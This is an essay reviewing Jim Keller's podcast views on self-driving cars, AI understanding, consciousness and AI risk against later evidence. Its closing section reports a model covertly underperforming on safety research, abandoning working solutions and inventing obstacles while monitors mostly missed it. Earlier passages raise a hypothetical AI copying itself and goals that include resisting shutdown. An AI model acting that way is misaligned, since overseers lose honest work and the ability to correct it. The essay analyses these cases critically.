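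Keller had a reservation about how self-driving cars are trained. "We're teaching them to drive with driving data", he told Fridman, but people don't learn from unlimited driving data. He said they start with an "intellectual framework" that covers physics, colours, surfaces, roads and laws, built up over years of handling things and being told to watch out, and driving is a small addition to it.

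Researchers have since tried to supply some of that background. Waymo's 2024 research model EMMA builds on Google's Gemini, which had already learned from general text and images, by training it on driving tasks. This work weakens Keller's 2021 objection, but it also suggests that he had identified something missing.

When Fridman said that pedestrians would make driving very difficult, Keller called it a "ballistics problem" because people move slowly enough for a car to work out where they could be in the next moment. He didn't conclude that cars had to understand people as well as a human driver does. Unlike human drivers, autonomous cars never lose attention, and they have cameras on all sides and, in some designs, radar. Keller expected them to have "a small number of accidents humans would have avoided" but to eliminate most of the others.

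### The safety record of driverless cars

Waymo provides the best evidence for this forecast. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The serious-injury estimate is less certain because those crashes are rare.

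Insurance claims point the same way. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted claims over 25.3 million miles and estimated how many human drivers would have caused over the same distance:

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

More recent results may be less favourable. In July 2026, Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* gave a smaller overall reduction, with Austin as an exception. A 68% reduction would still mean avoiding most crashes, as Keller predicted. Waymo's cars have also had some of the accidents he thought a human would avoid. In May 2025, the company recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

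None of this shows that Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's. Waymo uses laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, and drives only in areas it has mapped in detail. Tesla relies on cameras, and began removing radar from new cars a few months after Keller listed it among the advantages of self-driving. Tesla's claim that FSD has far fewer major collisions than human drivers doesn't test Keller's forecast, because a human is watching in those cars and can take over.

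Tesla's driverless taxis would be a fairer test, but their record is short. The company first removed the safety monitors from some of them in January 2026, and by December its taxi service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. On 22 July Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). But *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts six crash reports to the US regulator from driverless Tesla taxis in May and June alone.

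Motorhead counted 24 such crashes through September, over nearly 2 million miles. Together with Tesla's own announcements, including the one million miles that James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported at the start of September, the figures give a rough trend:

| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| To late July | 380,000 | 9 | 42,000 |
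| August | about 620,000 | 9 | 69,000 |
| September | just under 1 million | 6 | about 160,000 |

Monthly crashes rose in August, but miles driven rose faster. The periods don't match exactly and the numbers are small, so the improvement in the crash rate may not be real. The figures also don't establish the newsletter's headline claim that Tesla's taxis are less safe than people, because companies have to report minor bumps, whoever was at fault, and human drivers often never report them.

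Some of the crashes show where the software still fails. In five crashes since 2025, an employee was driving the taxi remotely, and in four of those the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no remote driver in any of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. Musk said at the December meeting that Tesla staff still use remote control to move stuck Cybercabs, the company's two-seat taxis without a steering wheel, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

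On 2 December Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether the total included supervised driving. It probably did, since otherwise the driverless fleet would have had to drive about 8 million miles in two months, after less than a million in September. Waymo had passed 200 million by August.

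## What Keller says about intelligence, consciousness and the future of AI

Keller's reservation about self-driving cars was that their networks lack the general framework of ideas people bring to driving. A few minutes later, Fridman wondered whether networks might reach that kind of conceptual understanding, even of physics, as they grew. Keller thought they probably would. "It's worse than that", he said, and predicted that AI would understand physics "in ways that we can't understand".

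### Six stages of physics

Keller supported this on the Lex Fridman Podcast with a short history of physics. He took three of its stages (reasoning, equations and programs) from a talk by Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, and added two earlier ones and a later one:

1. Habit: animals know that things fall, and a predator can cut off prey that swerves.
2. Gods: people put events down to divine action.
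3. Reasoning: people argue from what seems sensible, for example that big things should fall faster than small ones.
4. Equations: a formula predicts what will happen.
5. Programs: Wolfram looks for simple rules which, applied over and over, would produce the physical world. Keller liked this because a single equation solves few problems, while a program can have 100 million lines.
6. Data: a trained network finds the pattern, as in Software 2.0, and nobody writes the rules.

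Fridman suggested that the sixth stage would be beyond human explanation. Keller saw no reason for the stages to stop at six, and said that whatever understood the sixth could conceive of a seventh.

Keller had raised part of this idea in his first interview with Fridman, in 2020. He said that people used to guess at a function that fitted their data, and the guess counted as physics if it also predicted new data. Machine learning could now find "a pattern that has no function", he said, and he didn't know whether the results were completely describable in mathematics. They are, because a trained network is a function that its weights specify in full, although that function is far too long for anyone to take in.

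The order of the stages is also open to question. A hawk predicts where a rabbit will be but can't explain how. A network that predicts well without explaining anything resembles habit, which is at the bottom of Keller's list, as much as it resembles any stage above Wolfram's programs.

### Better predictions and closed doors

Keller's remark combines three claims: that AI will predict the physical world better than human theories do, that it will understand the world, and that people will not be able to share that understanding. Only the claim about prediction has strong evidence.

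Some of the best evidence comes from hurricanes. The usual computer models calculate a storm's path from equations for the movement of air and heat. Google DeepMind instead trained a network on decades of weather records and thousands of past storms. Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared its forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the network had predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. But much of its training data, which belongs to Keller's sixth stage, was produced with the equations of his fourth, because meteorologists create the global weather records by using an equation-based model to fill the gaps between observations.

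It is harder to say whether such a network understands storms. One reasonable test is whether it can handle a case unlike those it learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tried this with another weather network, FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all the strong hurricanes from its training data, then gave it the early stages of the strongest kind, and it forecast much weaker storms. When they removed strong hurricanes from only one ocean region, it forecast them better in that region, so it had applied something it learned from storms elsewhere. This looks like a partial grasp of the subject rather than an understanding beyond the human one.

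The best test so far of the claim that people will be shut out comes from theoretical computer science. In early November 2026 an AI system run by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem since about 2009. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about a body of data cannot, on most random inputs, get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The AI had proved something no human had managed to prove, but people could still follow the proof. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof-checking program Lean had certified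 the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

Keller's argument doesn't distinguish the ability to discover something from the ability to understand it afterwards. In his defence, a proof is a favourable case for human readers because it must consist of steps that someone can check. A neural network that predicts the weather has no such steps, and nobody can yet turn its weights into a theory of hurricanes. Future proofs may also be too long for anyone to read. For now, though, his claim that people can't understand such discoveries is a prediction, and the clearest case so far is evidence against it.

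Even with endless stages of understanding, the power to predict would have limits. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until a detailed forecast more than about two weeks ahead is hopeless, however clever the forecaster. Wolfram himself argues that the only way to learn what many simple programs will do is to run them.

### The brain as a small network

Fridman asked what Keller, as a hardware designer, would change about the brain. Keller first called it "really weird". He said the cerebral cortex, where we think we do most of our thinking, is only six or seven neurons thick, while large artificial networks are far deeper. He estimated that a signal takes about 300 milliseconds to get through. In his account, a person acts on the result if it is useful, but if it is merely interesting it goes back in as a new input, and this can continue for days.

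Several of Keller's figures need correcting. The cortex has six layers, but each is many neurons deep, and a column a twentieth of a millimetre wide contains roughly a hundred neurons. Signals also run sideways, backwards and between dozens of regions, so the layers don't correspond to steps in a calculation. Keller admitted he had forgotten the exact timing. *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (Thorpe, Fize and Marlot, 1996) found that the brain takes about 150 milliseconds to tell whether a photograph contains an animal. Keller also said the brain has 10 billion neurons. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion in 2009, about 16 billion of them in the cortex.

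His main idea still holds after these corrections, because the brain does reuse the same circuits. Language models do something similar. In *AI*, a November 2022 episode of the Jordan B Peterson Podcast with the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the icon carver Jonathan Pageau, Keller explained that a model predicts a word, adds it to the text and uses the longer text to predict the next one. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning this way before they answer, which is much closer to the mulling Keller described than anything available in 2021.

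He was less sure how to compare a brain with a computer. In 2020 he cited an estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second for the brain and predicted that engineers would build a machine capable of 10²⁰. They have since done so. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 10²⁰ takes 100,000 of them, and the largest AI data centre passed that number between August 2024 and June 2025. Keller warned in 2022 that the estimate for the brain "could be completely wrong". Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) concluded that 10¹⁵, a thousandth of the estimate Keller cited, was more likely than not to be enough. Because the estimates are so uncertain, passing 10²⁰ is weak evidence that a machine thinks as well as a person.

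Keller wanted to upgrade the human mind. He said people can hold only seven numbers in their heads, and asked why they shouldn't hold 100 or a million, have a built-in calculator, or see in four or eight dimensions. The figure of seven goes back to the psychologist George Miller in 1956. Later work by Nelson Cowan put the limit nearer four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

Fridman replied that such limits might be essential to the depth of human intelligence. Keller was unsure, and asked whether a brain that held a million numbers would lose its sense of being one person. He speculated that future humans might have many identities, with some higher level to organise them.

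A case that Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described in 1980 gives Fridman some support. After about 230 hours of practice, a student could repeat 79 random digits, largely by grouping them into running times that meant something to him. His small working memory had made him look for structure. But today's language models can take in an entire book at once and still answer questions that require reasoning, so a tiny working memory can't be necessary for intelligence in general, though it may still be necessary for human intelligence.

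### A story told half a second late

Keller had said of consciousness in 2020 that "nobody really knows", but he gave Fridman a fuller answer a year later. He described it as a narrative that runs half a second behind events, so people act before they are aware of doing so. In his account, there is only one narrative, although billions of neurons work in parallel beneath it. It takes place in a world that the brain constructs from signals, where a person can go over the past, imagine alternatives and plan. Hunger or anger can take it over. Keller said that what we call consciousness is the "somewhat circular observation" of all this.

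The half-second comes from experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who found that he had to stimulate the surface of the brain for about that long before patients felt anything. Researchers still dispute the delay, and some estimates for vision are nearer a fifth of a second. Keller's account also seems to contain a tension, since he says that consciousness arrives after the act but calls it a "super effective way to manage our affairs". The two claims fit together if the narrative comes too late to affect the current movement but in time for the next decision. Keller's examples of its uses, planning and building a detailed model of the person one is talking to, both fit this reading.

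To build such a machine, Keller would start with large arrays of neural networks and train them to create a world, tell stories in it, remember the past and imagine other futures. Fridman asked whether consciousness would then arise naturally. Keller asked in return whether the machine would look and feel conscious to Fridman, and added, "You seem conscious to me, but I don't know."

Fridman pressed Keller on whether something that looks conscious is conscious, and whether it would be acceptable to engineer something that only looks conscious. Keller didn't answer either question directly. He returned to what consciousness is for and said that the components together "manifest" it. He said that if people made intelligent beings that were surprising and fascinating to be with, those beings would "probably feel conscious like we do", and people would perceive them as conscious, adding, "I don't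 know why not, but you never know."

That answer makes one claim about the machine's inner life and another about how people react to it, and his reasons support only the claim about reactions. Chatbots have since made the difference obvious, because they learned from text by people who describe their feelings and can therefore describe feelings whether or not they have any.

Scientists who study consciousness disagree about whether the right computation is enough to produce it, a question Keller passed over. According to global workspace theory, a mental content becomes conscious when a system of limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised processes that run in parallel. This is close to Keller's picture, and a machine could in principle be built to work that way. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. On that view, an ordinary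 digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it ran a perfect simulation of a brain. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) assumed for the sake of argument that the right computation is enough, and checked existing AI systems against computational theories such as global workspace theory. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, and no obvious technical barrier to building one.

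Later Fridman asked whether an intelligent computer's possible experiences would be mostly fun or mostly suffering. Keller said only that good and evil are finely balanced in the world, for complicated reasons, and that the subject would take a long philosophical conversation.

### A hedgehog for $13

Keller said that if an AI as smart as Fridman cost five dollars, the toy hedgehog on Fridman's table, which he guessed cost $13, would have one. Fridman had hoped the toy wouldn't be smarter than he was, but Keller replied, "Well, everything's gonna be smarter than you." When Fridman objected that machines couldn't write compelling poetry or understand love, Keller said that most of humanity couldn't either.

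The price depends on whether the intelligence runs inside the toy or elsewhere. A server that can run a large language model costs about $250,000, so it would have to become 50,000 times cheaper. If only the hardware improves, at about 1.5 times a year, that would take some 27 years. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of an answer has recently, it would take a little over four. But the price of an answer depends partly on many customers sharing one machine, and a toy hedgehog with its own hardware wouldn't have that saving. Keller also allowed for an easier route, in which the toy is just smart enough to talk to something really smart. Manufacturers already sell soft toys that connect to a chatbot over the internet. In November 2025, FoloToy suspended sales of one, a bear called Kumma, after the consumer group PIRG found that it would discuss sex and tell children where to find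 knives.

Keller has kept to this forecast. Discussing customers for Tenstorrent in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jim Keller* (2024), he expected "another generation of AI going all over the place", in equipment, small data centres and research labs.

When discussing the far future, Keller cited the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain Banks, in which people live alongside vastly more intelligent AIs called Minds. The Minds can talk to a million humans at once because humans are so slow, but they spend most of their time in worlds they invent, which Keller called "infinite fun". Fridman suspected that endless fun would stop being fun, which Keller found sad. "Imagine being able to make a star, move planets around," he said.

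Keller said the Minds in Banks's novels take an interest in people for reasons "artificial to the story", meaning that they are kind because Banks wrote them that way.

### What a smarter machine would want

In the 2021 episode, Keller and Fridman did not discuss an AI takeover, the regulation of AI, or alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. When the conversation turned to extinction, Keller named meteors and volcanoes. Fridman asked whether those worried him more than bombs made by people, and Keller added solar flares.

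Near the end of their first interview, in 2020, Fridman asked Keller whether he shared the worry that superhuman AI would threaten humanity's existence. Keller thought superintelligence was likely but doubted it would be a threat. He said that animals, craftsmen and clever people all have their niches, and that something far smarter would have interests of its own. He couldn't see why it would hunt people down or fight over "some square foot of dirt". The only existential problem he accepted was one of self-esteem, for the 0.1% of people who base theirs on being the smartest person around, since everyone else has lived with smarter people from birth.

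Fridman then asked whether AI would inherit the darker side of human nature. Keller said that people live in tension between good and bad forces, and that he didn't know why AI would be different. He thought the malignant part limited itself, "although occasionally it's super horrible". This is hard to reconcile with his idea of separate niches, because if AI is as competitive as people are, its interests may well conflict with theirs.

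The discussion with Peterson and Pageau went much further. Pageau argued that AI would always be an extension of human intelligence, because people decide what counts as a good answer. "That won't be true at all," Keller said. He pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which improved by playing against itself until it beat the best humans. Pageau replied that people had still chosen the goal of winning. Keller said a system could experiment towards all kinds of things. He agreed that an AI might have goals people couldn't comprehend, and compared them to mathematicians' interests, which 99.99% of humanity can't understand. The comparison makes his claim milder, since mathematicians do understand one another.

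Keller also said that in ten years a friend of his would easily be able to afford a computer as smart as a human, and that the model on it "could go on Amazon and buy 100 more of those computers and copy itself". When Pageau asked why it would, Keller didn't offer a motive. He said that people with unchecked power typically run amok, that societies restrain them to some extent, and that humans and AI models would have to work out a similar balance.

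Keller referred to Banks's novels again when discussing an AI takeover. In the novels, humans pursue human goals and the smartest AIs, the Minds, pursue their own. Keller guessed that the goals of real humans and AIs would also differ enough that they wouldn't get in each other's way. He said people don't wake up intending to "stomp out all the cats". This time he didn't mention that Banks chose to make the Minds benevolent.

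Pageau thought someone would inevitably turn AI into a weapon. Keller answered that weapons don't need to be very intelligent to become more dangerous, and that the world has lived with atomic bombs since the 1940s because an attack would also ruin the attacker. He worried "a lot more about people burning down the world" than about AI. He thought AI couldn't be stopped, because "you can't stop a wave with your hand", but he wanted people to make sure it wasn't "a winner-take-all thing" and thought society could decide to regulate technology platforms funded by advertising.

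The standard objection to this optimism is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, and argues that almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal. He adds that very different goals call for many of the same means. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips can both benefit from more computers, more energy and protection from anyone who might switch them off.

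This also applies to the square foot of dirt. Humans wiped out most of the species they did because they wanted the land, not because they were hostile to them. An AI pursuing infinite fun would also need electricity, so it could need the same power station as humans even if they had no interests in common. The site that Amazon runs for Anthropic already draws about 1.1 gigawatts.

Keller came closest to answering Bostrom's argument when Pageau brought up the genie who grants a wish with consequences the wisher never foresaw. Keller said the moral of such stories is that unlimited wishes lead to one's downfall, and that people learn. He said a young person with unlimited drink gets over it in six months. This answer is about human excess, and it assumes that the wisher survives the mistake and can change the wish. Bostrom's argument puts that assumption in doubt.

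In a later interview, quoted on Tenstorrent's *Computer Architecture Podcast* page from his time as chief executive, Keller said AI was "not philosophical enough yet" to count as thinking. He said people go about their day with long-term aims, moral rules and their parents' instructions in mind, and he found it curious that large language models were starting to do the same. He was considering how to build a computer that would do this better, but he doesn't say in the quotation who would choose the moral rules.

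A later case shows how hard that choice is to enforce. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as capabilities research and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

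The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI said that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The drop therefore doesn't suggest a machine that wants to wipe out less intelligent beings. But the gap grew during training, OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Keller expected very intelligent machines to pursue their own interests, whereas GPT-6 Astra kept working on the tasks its developers gave it but did them badly without saying so.
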